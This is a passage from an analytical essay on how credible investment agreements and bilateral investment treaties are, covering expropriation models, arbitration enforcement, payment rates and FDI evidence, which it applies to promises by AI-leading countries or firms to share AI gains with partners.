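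Starting small can also help when one side doesn't know enough about the other. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) study a buyer who doesn't know the seller's costs. A high-cost seller may want to trade large volumes at high prices at first and then breach the contract. The buyer can remove that temptation by delaying payment and increasing volumes gradually. A partner unsure of the leader's honesty could send small consignments for a similar reason, although good behaviour over a small consignment is weak evidence of how the leader would behave over a large one.

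### When the host can manage alone

Everything so far assumes that the host earns nothing without the company. Suppose instead that after a seizure it can go on producing a fraction *f* of the same output every year, at no further cost. Breaking the agreement now brings in one year's whole output plus that fraction in every later year. The host keeps the agreement only if

*I* ≤ 4*d*²(1 − *f*)².

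The table gives the largest useful investment that an agreement can support, which is never more than 1.

| What the host can produce alone | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% of output | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 80% of output | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| All of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the lower rows, the host's patience does little to raise the investment that its promise can support. A host that values next year almost as much as this one also puts a high value on what it will earn alone next year. If it can produce 80% of the output without the company, even a discount factor of 0.99 supports an investment of only 0.16.

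How quickly the agreement fails depends on what the host would spend and earn if it ran the project alone. The worked example is harsh on the agreement because the host gets its later output free. Opp instead assumes that the host must pay for its own investment and earns a fixed fraction of the best possible *profit*. Under his condition, with *d* at 0.9 in the worked example, the best investment remains possible until that fraction reaches about 89%, and all investment stops once it passes 90%.

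The company's income shrinks long before then. To deter a seizure at the best level of investment, the company must give the host at least 20% of the yearly profit when the host could earn nothing alone, 65% when it could earn half that profit alone, and 92% when it could earn 80%. So a partner would have to watch the terms, because if it watched only the volume of trade, it might see nothing wrong until shortly before the end.

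Opp's model also implies that a host can lose by becoming more capable. Near the point where the deal breaks down, a small improvement in the host's skills makes a seizure more tempting, so the company cuts its investment and the host's income falls. In the example, that income drops from 0.99 to 0.90 a year when the company leaves. A leader might therefore have reason to stop short of replacing its partner. This reason disappears if AI lets it match or overtake the partner in one step.

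Opp found some support in the history of expropriation. By his account, Bolivia's government announced it would expropriate the gas sector but had to abandon the plan in 2006 because it lacked local expertise. He also cites Kobrin's finding that governments expropriated firms in extraction and utilities more readily than firms in manufacturing or trade, where foreign companies presumably had a larger technical lead. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler 2011) reports the same pattern for mines and oil companies, even after accounting for the size of those industries. But sunk costs and volatile prices could also explain the difference.

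A host's lack of expertise does not reliably protect a foreign investor. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, although a study that Opp cites put the productivity gap of its national oil company at up to 50%. Opp's model is consistent with this if the government was impatient enough. In the model, when a change of regime or a shortage of cash suddenly lowers the host's discount factor (the weight it gives to future income), the host expropriates, starting with the industries in which the foreigner's technical lead is smallest.

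In *Expropriation risk and technology* (2012), Opp describes the company's technical lead as the source of its property rights. If so, those rights last only as long as the lead does. In *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (2015), Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal likewise expect conflict between the host country and the company to grow as the country develops.

An AI leader's promise will also last only as long as the leader needs its partner, and a government's patience can't make up for the loss of that need. The fraction *f* would measure how well the leader could do with its own chips, data or money, and a partner should ask how fast AI is likely to raise *f*.

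### Would the company really stay away?

The model depends on the company's threat to leave after a seizure, but the company might not want to carry it out. If it leaves, the host loses future investment and the company loses future profit, so both would gain by starting again. A host that expects this has less reason to fear the company's departure.

To answer this objection, Thomas and Worrall look for a punishment that the two sides would not both want to cancel. The harshest one restarts the relationship rather than ending it, so the host goes back to small investments and years without payment.

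Agreements can still survive on this basis, though on worse terms for the company. Thomas and Worrall's example is a smaller-scale version of the worked example, and in both the best investment now needs a discount factor of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. With *d* at 0.9, the company would start by investing 0.10 instead of 0.41, and its best plan would be worth about 3.0 instead of 8.5. Most of the difference goes to the host. A host that can count on forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the agreement, so the company has to offer the host more to keep to it. Even if the host is extremely patient, the company can't hold the host's share below about two-thirds of the joint gains.

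An irreversible punishment has a different weakness, because it deters nothing further once it is in force. In 1962 Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to governments that took American property and failed to meet their obligations within six months. Thomas and Worrall report that the United States used it only once, against Sri Lanka in 1963, after its government nationalised three American companies' petrol distribution facilities. Sri Lanka then took nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities, since it had no more aid to lose.

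The host might also replace the company with a new investor. Ray considers a market in which newcomers know nothing about a defaulter's past. The defaulter can find another partner, but it has to start again on the poor terms of a new relationship. The host would face the same penalty if the old company forgave it but returned it to its initial terms. The penalty disappears if newcomers offer generous terms from the start, and Ray expects markets with such terms to be the most likely to collapse when other sanctions weaken.

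New investors who know that a government has broken contracts may stay away, even without an organised boycott. According to a common view, once capital could move freely, governments' fear of losing this investment made their contracts with foreign firms self-enforcing. Wellhausen (2012) begins from that view in *When Governments Break Contracts* and studies why governments in emerging economies broke contracts anyway.

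An AI leader could replace a partner that brings only cash much more easily than one that is the only maker of a particular machine. But a partner may also be under strong pressure to come back after the leader breaks a promise. The company in Thomas and Worrall's model has many other projects around the world, whereas a country that wants the most advanced AI may have only one or two places to get it.

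The partner's position improves if it can take something too. *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2014) models two parties who both invest and can each seize part of their joint output. If neither party is averse to risk, one may at first invest more than is efficient and receive nothing. The terms then move in its favour until they reach a division that no longer depends on the original bargain. That division is still limited by what each side could seize, so a partner that can seize part of the joint output has a claim that doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill.

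## What does an investment treaty promise, and do states pay when they lose?

A self-enforcing agreement lasts only while the host state still wants something from the investor. Investment treaties are meant to protect investors after that point. In a bilateral investment treaty (BIT), two states promise to protect each other's investors and usually let those investors sue before a private tribunal. If the system works, a government that seizes a foreign company's mine has to pay for it, even if it no longer needs the company.

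### The clauses of a typical treaty

A typical BIT lets a state expropriate foreign property for a public purpose, without discrimination and by a lawful procedure, as long as it promptly pays compensation. Compensation is usually the property's market value just before news of the taking got out. The expropriation clause normally covers creeping expropriation too, but tribunals have generally required that the owner lost nearly all the value or control of the investment, so a new tax that takes a third of the profits would rarely qualify.

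Investors with smaller losses usually rely on a vague promise of "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals have applied it to governments that acted arbitrarily, denied an investor a fair hearing, or defeated expectations they had encouraged. *Compliance politics and international investment disputes* (Strain, Lie and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over a gas-liquefaction plant in Egypt that stopped receiving gas. In 2018 a tribunal ordered Egypt to pay the investor, Unión Fenosa Gas, $2.01 billion for unfair treatment under Egypt's 1992 treaty with Spain. Critics think such a vague standard lets arbitrators second-guess ordinary regulation. Defenders can reply that governments would easily get around a precise standard, as the history of covert takings suggests. Most treaties also promise that investors can move their money out of the country, which addresses the transfer risk that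 American companies have faced in Argentina.

These promises would mean little if the host's own courts made the final ruling on disputes, so each state consents in the treaty to arbitration with investors from the other state. An investor accepts this standing offer by filing a claim, without further consent from the host or help from its home state. Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and the two sides or an outside body choose the third.

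Tribunals almost always award money. Of the 260 awards that Strain and colleagues examined, only 19 included any other remedy. A partner that lost access to AI systems, or a vote on their use, that it had bargained for under a sharing promise could therefore expect a tribunal to award compensation but probably not to restore the access or the vote.

A state might try to escape its promises by leaving the treaty, so most treaties have a sunset clause, which protects existing investments after the state leaves, often for ten to twenty years. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments in dozens of countries, has a twenty-year sunset period. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-compliant State*, the investment lawyer Nikos Lavranos mentions a claim that an investor brought after a withdrawal had taken effect.

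A sunset clause restrains a state that leaves on its own. It gives much less protection when both governments want to end the treaty, since they can agree to cancel the clause as well. Most EU members did this in 2020 for the BITs among themselves, and the investors whose property the clauses protected had no vote.

BITs also protect only certain people and certain kinds of property. Shares in an AI company would normally count as an investment, so a foreign shareholder could use a treaty if there was one between its country and the company's. A government that ships chips in exchange for a share of future profits may not count as an investor, and some treaties exclude ordinary debts from the sale of goods. Such a government would need a treaty written to cover this kind of deal.

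### Who decides what security requires

Many treaties let a state set its promises aside to protect its essential security. How much this weakens the treaty depends on who judges whether the danger is real. The 1991 treaty between the United States and Argentina allowed measures "necessary" for public order or essential security. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, American investors sued over emergency measures that had cut the income of their gas companies, and Argentina relied on this exception. The tribunals decided for themselves whether the measures had been necessary. One rejected the defence in 2005, while another excused Argentina in 2006 for the worst period of the crisis.

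The United States' 2012 model treaty, the template its negotiators start from, instead allows a state to apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Lawyers call this wording self-judging. A tribunal might still review whether the state acted in good faith, though lawyers disagree about how far that review could go. A footnote in the American trade agreement with Peru rules out that review by requiring a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a state invokes it.

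A government would have some trouble justifying the seizure of a copper mine on security grounds. If it took foreigners' shares in its leading AI company, or cut a partner off from the best models, a security justification would be more plausible and might be genuine. Under a self-judging clause, claiming that justification could be enough to defeat the case. A partner would do better with an exception that let the leader take control in an emergency but still required it to pay for what it took.

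### From award to money

Suppose a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, orders a state to pay $100 million and the state does nothing. Three articles of the ICSID Convention govern what follows, and ICSID (2024) explains them in a background paper on compliance.

Article 53 makes the award binding and rules out any appeal to a national court. The losing state can ask a new ICSID committee to annul the award, but only on narrow grounds, such as a corrupt arbitrator or a tribunal that plainly exceeded its powers. Under Article 54, every member state must enforce the money part of the award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts. The creditor brings a certified copy, and the court checks only that it is authentic. The drafters voted against letting courts refuse enforcement on grounds of public policy.

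Courts enforce awards made outside ICSID under the New York Convention of 1958, which allows them to refuse if, for example, the arbitration agreement was invalid or enforcement would offend public policy. Courts in the country where the arbitration legally took place can also set the award aside. This gives a losing state more room to resist, but it also offers some protection against fraud. The English High Court set aside two awards against Nigeria worth $11 billion in a contract dispute, after finding that the claimant had obtained the contract by bribery and lied in the arbitration (Gonzalez, Achtouk-Spivak and Morag, 2026, *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends*).

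Even an ICSID creditor with a favourable court order may not get paid, because Article 55 preserves each country's rules on immunity from execution. Lawyers separate recognition (a court accepts that the award is binding) and enforcement (it orders the debtor to pay) from execution (officials seize property). Courts generally won't let a creditor seize an embassy, a warship or a central bank's reserves, so creditors look for commercial property, such as an office building that the state rents out. They may also try to seize a state-owned company's assets, though courts usually treat the company as separate from the state. In one case that Strain and colleagues cite, investors with an award against Zimbabwe successfully pursued the assets of its agricultural development bank in New York.

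The creditor therefore needs a third country where the courts are willing to enforce the award and the debtor has commercial property. Courts are usually willing to recognise awards, and ICSID found that an overwhelming majority of 124 published decisions favoured enforcement. But according to SCC Online (2026), Colombia's Supreme Court refused in 2024 to recognise an award that the mining company Rusoro had won against Venezuela, because it considered Venezuela immune. If the losing state is an ICSID member, Article 54 binds its own courts too, but a government determined not to pay may be able to influence them or change the law. ICSID has no officers to collect the debt, and the Convention doesn't give its secretariat a way to monitor who has paid.

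An award often reopens the bargaining. Egypt applied to annul the $2.01 billion gas-plant award, while the investor, Unión Fenosa Gas, went to court in the United States, Britain, Luxembourg, the British Virgin Islands and the Netherlands. The award gave the investor bargaining power, and the two sides settled in February 2020. The settlement collapsed during the pandemic, but they revived it in December and completed it in March 2021. Production at the plant resumed and the investor's business was restructured, but the settlement included no direct payment by Egypt.

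Courts may not be the main source of pressure on states to pay. Daniel Peat studied five awards that Argentina resisted for years and then paid in part, and concluded that the mechanisms for enforcing awards had little influence on its decision (summarised in Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022, *Compliance with ISDS Awards*). He found that public and parliamentary opinion mattered, as did Argentina's access to bond markets and development-bank loans, and the trade preferences that the United States had suspended over the unpaid debts. The financial and trade pressures came from outside Argentina, and a state that needed neither foreign loans nor favourable trade terms would have felt them much less.

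### Why the payment counts disagree

ICSID reports that creditors collected on or settled 108 of the 111 damages awards with a known outcome, or 97%. Its staff studied awards made by the end of 2021 and had information on 151 that ordered damages. The loser paid or reached a settlement in 100 of these, the creditor succeeded through enforcement in eight, and enforcement failed in three.

ICSID left the other 40 awards out of the percentage because enforcement was still pending, the creditor hadn't sought it, or nobody knew the result. Since enforcement normally starts when a loser hasn't paid, leaving these awards out removes many of the hardest cases. The rate for all 151 awards will end up between 72%, if none of those 40 creditors is ever satisfied, and 98%, if all of them are.

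ICSID also counts an award as "satisfied" if the parties reach any settlement or the creditor accepts partial payment. Pakistan, for example, settled an award to the Turkish company Karkey without paying money. Strain and colleagues put the award at $845 million and report that Pakistan released the company's detained ships and both sides dropped their other lawsuits. The settlement may have been good for Karkey, but a creditor who faces another five years in court may also accept a poor offer.

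Strain and colleagues built their dataset for COPIID, a compliance research project funded by the Research Council of Norway. It covers ICSID and non-ICSID awards under investment treaties up to the end of 2020, using evidence that was public by the end of 2022. In an earlier COPIID paper, Chernykh and colleagues studied 46 awards against countries that investors seldom sue. They compared these with Emmanuel Gaillard and Ilija Mitrev Penusliski's study of 170 awards against the 32 most-sued states.

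| Study | Awards covered | Paid or satisfied | Not paid | Unknown or otherwise set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSID | 151 ICSID damages awards | 108 | 3 | 40 |
| Strain and colleagues | 236 treaty awards | 101 | 10 | 108 unknown, 17 annulled |
| Chernykh and colleagues | 46 awards against rarely sued states | 15 | 7 | 24 |
| Gaillard and Penusliski | 170 awards against the most-sued states | 85 | no separate count | 51 unknown, 34 with annulment pending |

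Strain and colleagues therefore found evidence of payment in only 43% of awards, compared with ICSID's 97%. The figures differ mainly because the two studies treated missing information differently, not because they found that states behaved differently. If we leave out the unknown and annulled awards, much as ICSID did, 101 of the remaining 111 were at least partly paid, or 91%. ICSID's staff also had the advantage of being able to ask creditors privately.

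A new creditor shouldn't rely on either high figure. Payment is easier to confirm than a final refusal, since a state can delay for decades without announcing that it won't pay. Strain and colleagues recorded a refusal only when they were highly certain that the state would not pay. They also counted partial payments as payments. One of their examples is Venezuela, which had paid the mining company Gold Reserve over $250 million under a settlement but was still $930 million behind.

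States that do pay often pay late. Chernykh and colleagues found only three of 46 cases in which a state clearly paid without either side first starting further proceedings. In the larger COPIID dataset, one side sought to annul or set aside the award in 68% of disputes, though most attempts failed.

Lavranos's yearly index, the source of most newspaper rankings, counts unpaid awards against the twenty states that investors have sued most, including awards that a state is still trying to annul. It doesn't calculate a payment rate. Infobae's *España lidera el ranking de laudos impagados con 25 casos* (2026) reports the results of the fifth edition, published in September 2026. Spain has the most unpaid awards, 25, but ranks a distant third by value, at just over $2 billion. Venezuela has 24 worth $19.3 billion, and Russia has 13 worth $61.8 billion, most of it from the claims over the oil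 company Yukos.

A state can pay most of the awards against it and still rank high in a count of unpaid awards. According to Libertad Digital's *Vergüenza internacional* (2026), Mexico is fourth in the new index, with nine unpaid awards. Yet in the COPIID data, which stop earlier, Mexico is the only state with more than four awards against it that had paid over 85% of them. Argentina has six unpaid awards in the new index but had paid 83% of the awards against it in the COPIID data.

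Not everyone who counts compliance is neutral. ICSID has an interest in showing that its awards are worth having, and describes compliance as vital to users' confidence. Lavranos, secretary general of a European federation for investment arbitration, argues in *Spain’s and the EU’s hypocrisy on upholding international law* that Spain should pay. The COPIID researchers have less obvious reasons to want a particular answer. In each case, the definitions explain more of the result than any bias does.

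The average payment rate matters less to a prospective partner than how often debtors like its own have paid similar debts. Strain and colleagues found that fairly few awards below $100 million went unpaid, but that awards above $1 billion were evenly split between paid and unpaid. Few awards are that large, but we would expect this pattern from the commitment problem, because a state that owes more has more reason to resist paying.

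The chip deal, in which the chips cost $10 billion and breaking the promise costs the leader $4 billion, shows what an even split would mean. Add a treaty, and let *p* be the chance that the partner eventually collects the promised payment *S* through arbitration. A self-interested leader now expects to lose $4 billion plus *p* × *S* by defaulting. It keeps its promise only if

*S* ≤ $4 billion ÷ (1 − *p*).

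With *p* at one-half, the largest payment the partner can count on is $8 billion, which doesn't cover the chips. The deal becomes possible when *p* reaches 60%, and the $15 billion payment they agreed on requires about 73%. These figures leave out legal costs and delay. *p* also includes the chance of winning, which is far from certain. Infobae reports that of 1,112 concluded cases, tribunals decided 38.3% for the state and 28.4% for the investor, and most of the rest were settled or dropped.

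### Spain's renewable-energy awards

Spain encouraged investors to build solar and wind farms by promising subsidies, then cut them between 2010 and 2014, when the investors could no longer take their money back. Spanish courts dismissed virtually all the claims investors brought over the reforms, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). Foreign investors also brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. Daily Jus' *2025 arbitration year in review spain* (2026) counts 52 claims against Spain, of which it had lost 27, though some of those awards were still under challenge.

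Many of the investors come from other EU countries, which gives Spain a legal argument for not paying. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that an investor from one member state can't use this kind of arbitration against another, because such arbitration takes questions of EU law away from EU courts. In 2025 the European Commission added that it would be illegal state aid for Spain to pay an award to the Antin group of investors. Spain therefore has conflicting obligations about whether to pay. But it accepted both sets of rules, and the investors had built their plants before the court's ruling.

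Courts inside the EU have followed the Court of Justice, so the creditors turned to courts outside it. In 2023 the High Court of Australia held that Spain had given up its immunity from recognition and enforcement by joining the ICSID Convention. Australian courts could therefore recognise and enforce a €101 million award but not execute it against Spanish property, as the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *States Comply Less With Investment Treaty Arbitration Awards* explains. English courts reached the same view on immunity in 2023 and 2024. The UK Supreme Court confirmed it in March 2026, in a case that Spain fought alongside Zimbabwe, according to Libertad Digital's *Sánchez reivindica el "derecho internacional" mientras incumple 27 condenas por las renovables* (2026).

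In the United States, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2024 that Spain could not use sovereign immunity to block these cases. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, which left the lower court's decision in place without deciding the legal question. Romania Insider's *Washington Verdict* nevertheless presents the refusal as a ruling that EU law is no excuse for non-payment. Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports that Spain will keep fighting enforcement, using points that the Trump administration raised in the litigation. A debtor may therefore benefit from what the government tells the judges, even in a country with independent courts.

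Some creditors have sold their awards to firms that specialise in collecting them. In June 2025 one buyer, Blasket Renewable Investments, received $32 million from Spain for an award made in 2021. The Global Legal Post's *Investors using media to pressurise states into paying $83bn* describes this as Spain's first payment. A report by Thorndon Partners, a communications firm that works on such disputes, suggests that press attention helped Blasket get paid before other creditors. But Thorndon sells that kind of service, and Blasket had also been pursuing Spain in court, so one payment can't show whether the press attention or the litigation worked. Selling an award may make it harder to collect. Gonzalez and colleagues report that in November 2025 the English High Court refused to let a buyer enforce an ICSID award, although American and Australian courts generally allow it. The buyer has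 permission to appeal.

Spain had 25 unpaid awards in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, despite its defeats in foreign courts. Infobae puts the unpaid compensation at about €1.75 billion and the interest, legal costs and other charges at nearly €600 million more. Resisting payment has therefore added about a third to the bill. That is expensive, but a government can leave the bill to its successors. It can also try to buy creditors off. Strain and colleagues mention that one investor, Masdar, gave up its damages in return for a place in a new Spanish incentive scheme.

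Spain is a rich democracy whose government and companies do business all over the world, and it could easily pay the whole debt. Its creditors have won judgments in several of the most important legal systems outside the EU, yet they have collected very little. A partner should therefore not assume that a wealthy AI leader with respectable courts would pay promptly.

### Venezuela and the sale of Citgo

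Venezuela's creditors had a different problem. Citgo, an oil refiner in the United States, was a very valuable asset, but the state did not own it directly. Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, owned it through a Delaware company called PDV Holding.

Crystallex, a Canadian mining company that had lost its rights to a large Venezuelan gold deposit, was the first creditor to win access to PDVSA's property. In 2016 an ICSID tribunal awarded it about $1.2 billion plus interest. Crystallex later settled with Venezuela, but the settlement did not last. The company also argued in federal court in Delaware that PDVSA was not really separate from the government. The court agreed in 2018, ruling that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so completely that a creditor of the state could go after PDVSA's property, including its shares in PDV Holding.

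Other creditors then sought payment too, including ConocoPhillips, which wanted compensation for its seized oil projects. Its main ICSID award is one of the largest ever made, and SCC Online listed $8.4 billion of it as unpaid in May 2026. In November 2025 the Delaware judge approved a sale of PDV Holding's shares for about $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, a company backed by the investment firm Elliott.

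By Lavranos's count, Venezuela owes $19.3 billion on unpaid awards. The approved price was less than a third of that, and some of the creditors in the queue were bondholders with no award. When a debtor has only one good asset that creditors can reach, a creditor's place in line may matter more than the strength of its case. The amount Venezuela owes on awards is also still growing. It was $17.3 billion in the 2025 edition of the index, according to Libertad Digital, and rose by $2 billion in the 2026 edition.

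The judge's order was not enough to transfer the company, because US sanctions on Venezuela meant the buyer also needed a licence from the US Treasury. The creditors therefore depended on two branches of the same foreign government, with a court ordering the sale and the executive allowing it.

Venezuela could do little to prevent any of this, because it could not move Citgo's refineries out of the United States. It had been the host state in the oil fields, where it had power over the foreigners' equipment, but at Citgo it was the foreign owner with a sunk investment, and its creditors could go to a court it could not overrule.

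## Do investment treaties change what investors do?

A company deciding whether to build a mine abroad has to judge how far it can rely on the host government's promises. If investment treaties make those promises more believable, companies should invest more in a country after its government signs one. Researchers have looked for this effect since the late 1990s. Their results matter to anyone who wants to use a treaty to protect a promise to share the gains from AI, because companies that invest in a country risk money on their own estimate of *p*, the chance of collecting if the host breaks its word.

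### Why a simple comparison misleads

Some researchers track whether a host country's total foreign investment rises as it signs more treaties. Others look at pairs of countries, such as Germany and Egypt, and compare investment between pairs with and without a treaty. They allow for the size of the two economies, the distance between them and other likely influences.

Suppose German companies invest $1 billion a year in a country before it signs a treaty with Germany, and $1.5 billion a year afterwards. Over the same period, investment between similar pairs of countries without a treaty rises from $1 billion to $1.3 billion. Investment rose by $200 million a year more with the treaty, but the treaty caused none of that difference if the two governments negotiated it because German carmakers had already decided to spend the $200 million and wanted protection for it.

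This selection problem affects the whole field. Lee and Johnston's *Improving Reputation BIT by BIT* cites Emma Aisbett's warning that countries are more likely to sign a treaty if more capital already flows between them. The bias can also run the other way. A government may sign treaties because investors are avoiding its country, and comparing it with countries that attract more investment would then make a useful treaty look ineffective.

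Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each pair of countries only with its own past. This controls for permanent differences between pairs, such as a shared language, but not for an investment boom that was about to start anyway. Researchers can also look for an instrument, something that makes a treaty more likely but affects investment in no other way. A wave of treaty-signing among a country's neighbours might qualify.

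Estimates of how much a treaty raises the yearly flow of investment between two countries depend a good deal on the method used. Bellak (2015), in *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements*, compared such estimates and found an average of 24% in models that ignored the selection problem and 4% in models that tried to allow for it.

### An average close to zero

Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2020), in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, pooled 2,107 estimates from 74 studies, with data from 1970 to 2017. They converted each estimate into a partial correlation, because the studies measure investment in different ways. A partial correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that here shows how closely investment moves with treaties when other influences stay fixed. The plain average for BITs was 0.047, and methods that give more weight to precise estimates put it between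 0.014 and 0.039. By comparison, three-quarters of the partial correlations in a broad survey of economic research were above 0.07. Brada and his colleagues concluded that the effect was so small that it might as well be zero.

Brada and colleagues also doubted whether the studies could have found a modest effect. If the true effect was as small as their weighted average, a typical estimate had only a 16% chance of detecting it. Only about a tenth of the estimates reached the usual standard of an 80% chance. They therefore accepted that treaties may have a positive effect that current methods miss. They calculated that a study following best practice would find a larger effect, which they considered small but relevant to policy.

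A partial correlation shows how reliably investment moves with treaties, but not how far it moves. Bellak worked in percentages instead, which meant using fewer studies, and he tried to remove publication bias. A study with little data can produce a statistically significant result only if its estimate happens to be large. If journals prefer significant results, the least precise of the published estimates will therefore tend to be the largest. In its simplest form, the correction fits the line

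reported effect = *a* + *b* × standard error.

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is, and *b* shows how much the reported effects grow as the standard error rises. The corrected effect is *a*, the effect a perfectly precise study would report.

| Effect of one treaty on | Number of estimates | Plain average | Corrected | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment from the treaty partner | 79 | 13.8% | 8.2% | No |
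| Accumulated investment from the treaty partner | 11 | 8.7% | 3.2% | No |
| Yearly investment from all countries | 111 | 9.1% | 2.3% | Yes |

Even if each treaty has a small effect, many treaties together could have a large one. Bellak considered 2.3% negligible because investment flows vary so much from year to year, but that figure is for one extra treaty. Lee and Johnston counted an average of about 25 treaties per developing country in 2006. If each raised yearly investment by 2.3%, a country with 25 treaties would receive over 75% more than it would with none, though the effect of each extra treaty almost certainly shrinks as treaties accumulate.

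Brada and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies might not respond much to investment treaties. Arbitration can cost more than $5 million, the investor has at best an even chance of winning, and tribunals often award less than the investor claimed. Governments have also signed more than 3,000 BITs, many with countries that have little capital to invest abroad. Some companies may not know about the treaties. Bauerle Danzman (2016), in *Contracting with Whom?*, cites research by the legal scholar Jason Yackee, who found that many large American firms were unaware of them or indifferent to them.

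These explanations apply less to a sharing promise. A government that negotiates its own treaty over $10 billion of chips knows what the treaty contains, and a $5 million legal bill wouldn't deter it. A treaty can also be valuable to investors who didn't consider it before investing. In separate work, Brada and three co-authors found that a company's share price rises when it wins even a partial award.

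### Does the right to sue make the difference?

An average over thousands of treaties mixes strong promises with weak ones. In 2008 Yackee separated the treaties that gave investors meaningful access to arbitration from those that didn't. If enforcement made promises credible, the strong treaties should have attracted more investment. According to Lee and Johnston, he found that even the strong treaties had little effect, and Axel Berger and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2011.

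*A Granular Approach to the Effects of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, by Desbordes, used different data and reached the opposite conclusion. Official statistics record money that crosses borders, so they leave out projects financed locally and show the wrong origin for money that passes through a tax haven. Desbordes instead counted new foreign projects, including takeovers, from 2004 to 2010 across roughly 25,000 pairs of countries, about 7% of which had a treaty. He allowed for the characteristics of each country, links such as a common language, and the number of projects in 2003.

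Pairs of countries whose treaty gave investors access to arbitration had 35% more projects. Once arbitration was taken into account, the other provisions, including the promises of fair treatment and of compensation for expropriation, made no detectable difference. This makes sense if investors think a promise is worth little unless they can sue over it.

His result conflicts less with the pooled average than it seems to. Investment varies so much among 25,000 pairs of countries, even after adjusting for size and distance, that a treaty can raise it by 35% and still explain very little of the variation. That 35% increase is equivalent to a partial correlation of only about 0.03, well within the range that Brada and colleagues call negligible.

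Desbordes tested for selection in several ways. Treaties that governments had ratified but not yet brought into force did not go with higher investment, as they should have if growing investment was causing the treaties. He also compared industries within the same pair of countries in the same year. A treaty raised investment in metals 28% more than in textiles, which need a much smaller initial outlay. Fear of losing a sunk investment would explain that difference better than a general boom in business between the two countries. However, when he added a measure of trade costs, his estimate of the average treaty's effect fell from 25% to 16%, so other ties between the countries probably account for part of the original estimate.

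New treaties had no detectable effect when he compared the same pairs of countries from year to year. His estimates were +5% and −6%, depending on which list of treaties he used. Desbordes gives fair reasons to distrust this version. Companies start foreign projects at irregular intervals, many treaties were in force before his data begin, and a new treaty may take years to have any effect on investors. But the 35% estimate comes from comparing pairs of countries that chose to sign a treaty with pairs that didn't, and he found no detectable effect with the method best suited to removing lasting differences between them.

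### Where bargains decay fastest

If treaties protect investors against the obsolescing bargain, they should matter most in industries where bargains decay most. Bauerle Danzman tested this on infrastructure. A water company can't move its pipes, its customers can vote, and the government often still has people who could run the system without the company. In Cochabamba, Bolivia, a foreign venture raised water charges to pay for improvements. After violent protests in 2000, the company pulled out and the state took the service back.

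Her data cover 114 developing countries from 1985 to 2011. She compared private investment in each country's infrastructure, most of it foreign, with the number of treaties the country had with rich capital-exporting states. Each additional treaty that guaranteed arbitration was associated with 12% to 31% more infrastructure investment, depending on the statistical model, although the gains shrank as treaties accumulated. Treaties without that guarantee had no detectable effect on infrastructure investment. Even treaties with it had no detectable effect on total foreign investment.

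The evidence that treaties affect infrastructure differently from other industries is weaker than it looks. A statistically significant result for one but not the other doesn't prove that the two differ. In one of her models, a country's first strong treaty is associated with roughly 14% more infrastructure investment and 5% more total investment, but the margins of error are so wide that chance could explain the gap. Desbordes found no clear difference between manufacturing, services and natural resources either, though his comparison of metals with textiles fits her reasoning.

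The two also disagree about how to deal with selection. Bauerle Danzman used treaty-signing in the rest of the region and the world as instruments, and her tests gave no sign that selection was distorting the results. Those tests are reliable only if the instruments are valid. Desbordes tried similar instruments and rejected them because investment in one country often depends on investment in its neighbours, so treaties signed by the neighbours could directly affect investment in that country.

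A partner that ships chips to an AI leader is more like the water company than like the average foreign investor, because it deals directly with a government and can't take back what it has supplied. If Bauerle Danzman is right, a treaty with a strong arbitration clause could be worth more to such a partner than to foreign investors on average.

### The treaty or the powerful home state?

Lee and Johnston thought the effect of a treaty might depend on who else had signed it. They studied 125 developing countries from 1971 to 2006 and separately counted treaties with six large economies (the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and, from 2000, China). By 2006 the average developing country had three such treaties and about 22 others. Signing one with any of the six was associated with 10.3% more foreign investment the following year, and the long-run effect was nearly twice as large.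 Treaties with other countries had no detectable effect.

They attribute the difference to power. A government that breaks a treaty with the United States may lose aid, loans or trade preferences, while one that breaks a treaty with a small country has less to fear. On this view, the treaty makes a breach easier to see and gives the investor's home state a clear reason to step in, but investors are relying on that state's strength.

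The six economies are also major sources of capital, so their own companies could account for the whole increase. To check this, Lee and Johnston took investment from 21 OECD countries and subtracted whatever came from the treaty partner. Investment from the other countries rose too. They call this an umbrella effect. If a government treats American companies better because it fears the US government, risk insurers and other investors may notice and conclude that the country is safer for everyone.

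The umbrella effect deals with one objection but makes another more pressing, that investors may be responding to something other than the treaty. As Lee and Johnston acknowledge, the United States may have no incentive to protect a French company's mine. A government that signs a treaty with the United States is often opening its economy in other ways at the same time, and those changes may attract French investors instead. Lee and Johnston's model allows for economic growth, openness to trade and the country's lasting characteristics, but it does not directly measure policy towards foreign companies.

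Powerful states also tend to write stronger treaties. Lee and Johnston cite research by Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt, who found that the home state's power and preferences were the main influence on how enforceable a treaty was. Lee and Johnston's own count doesn't distinguish treaties by their arbitration clauses, so stronger arbitration clauses could explain part of the advantage they attribute to power.

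Other evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Desbordes found no sign that treaties work better between a rich and a poor country than between two developing ones. This favours the legal explanation, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. In the pooled data, Brada and colleagues found larger, though still small, effects in studies of investment from advanced economies. This fits the argument about power, but the same pattern would appear if rich countries simply had more money to invest.

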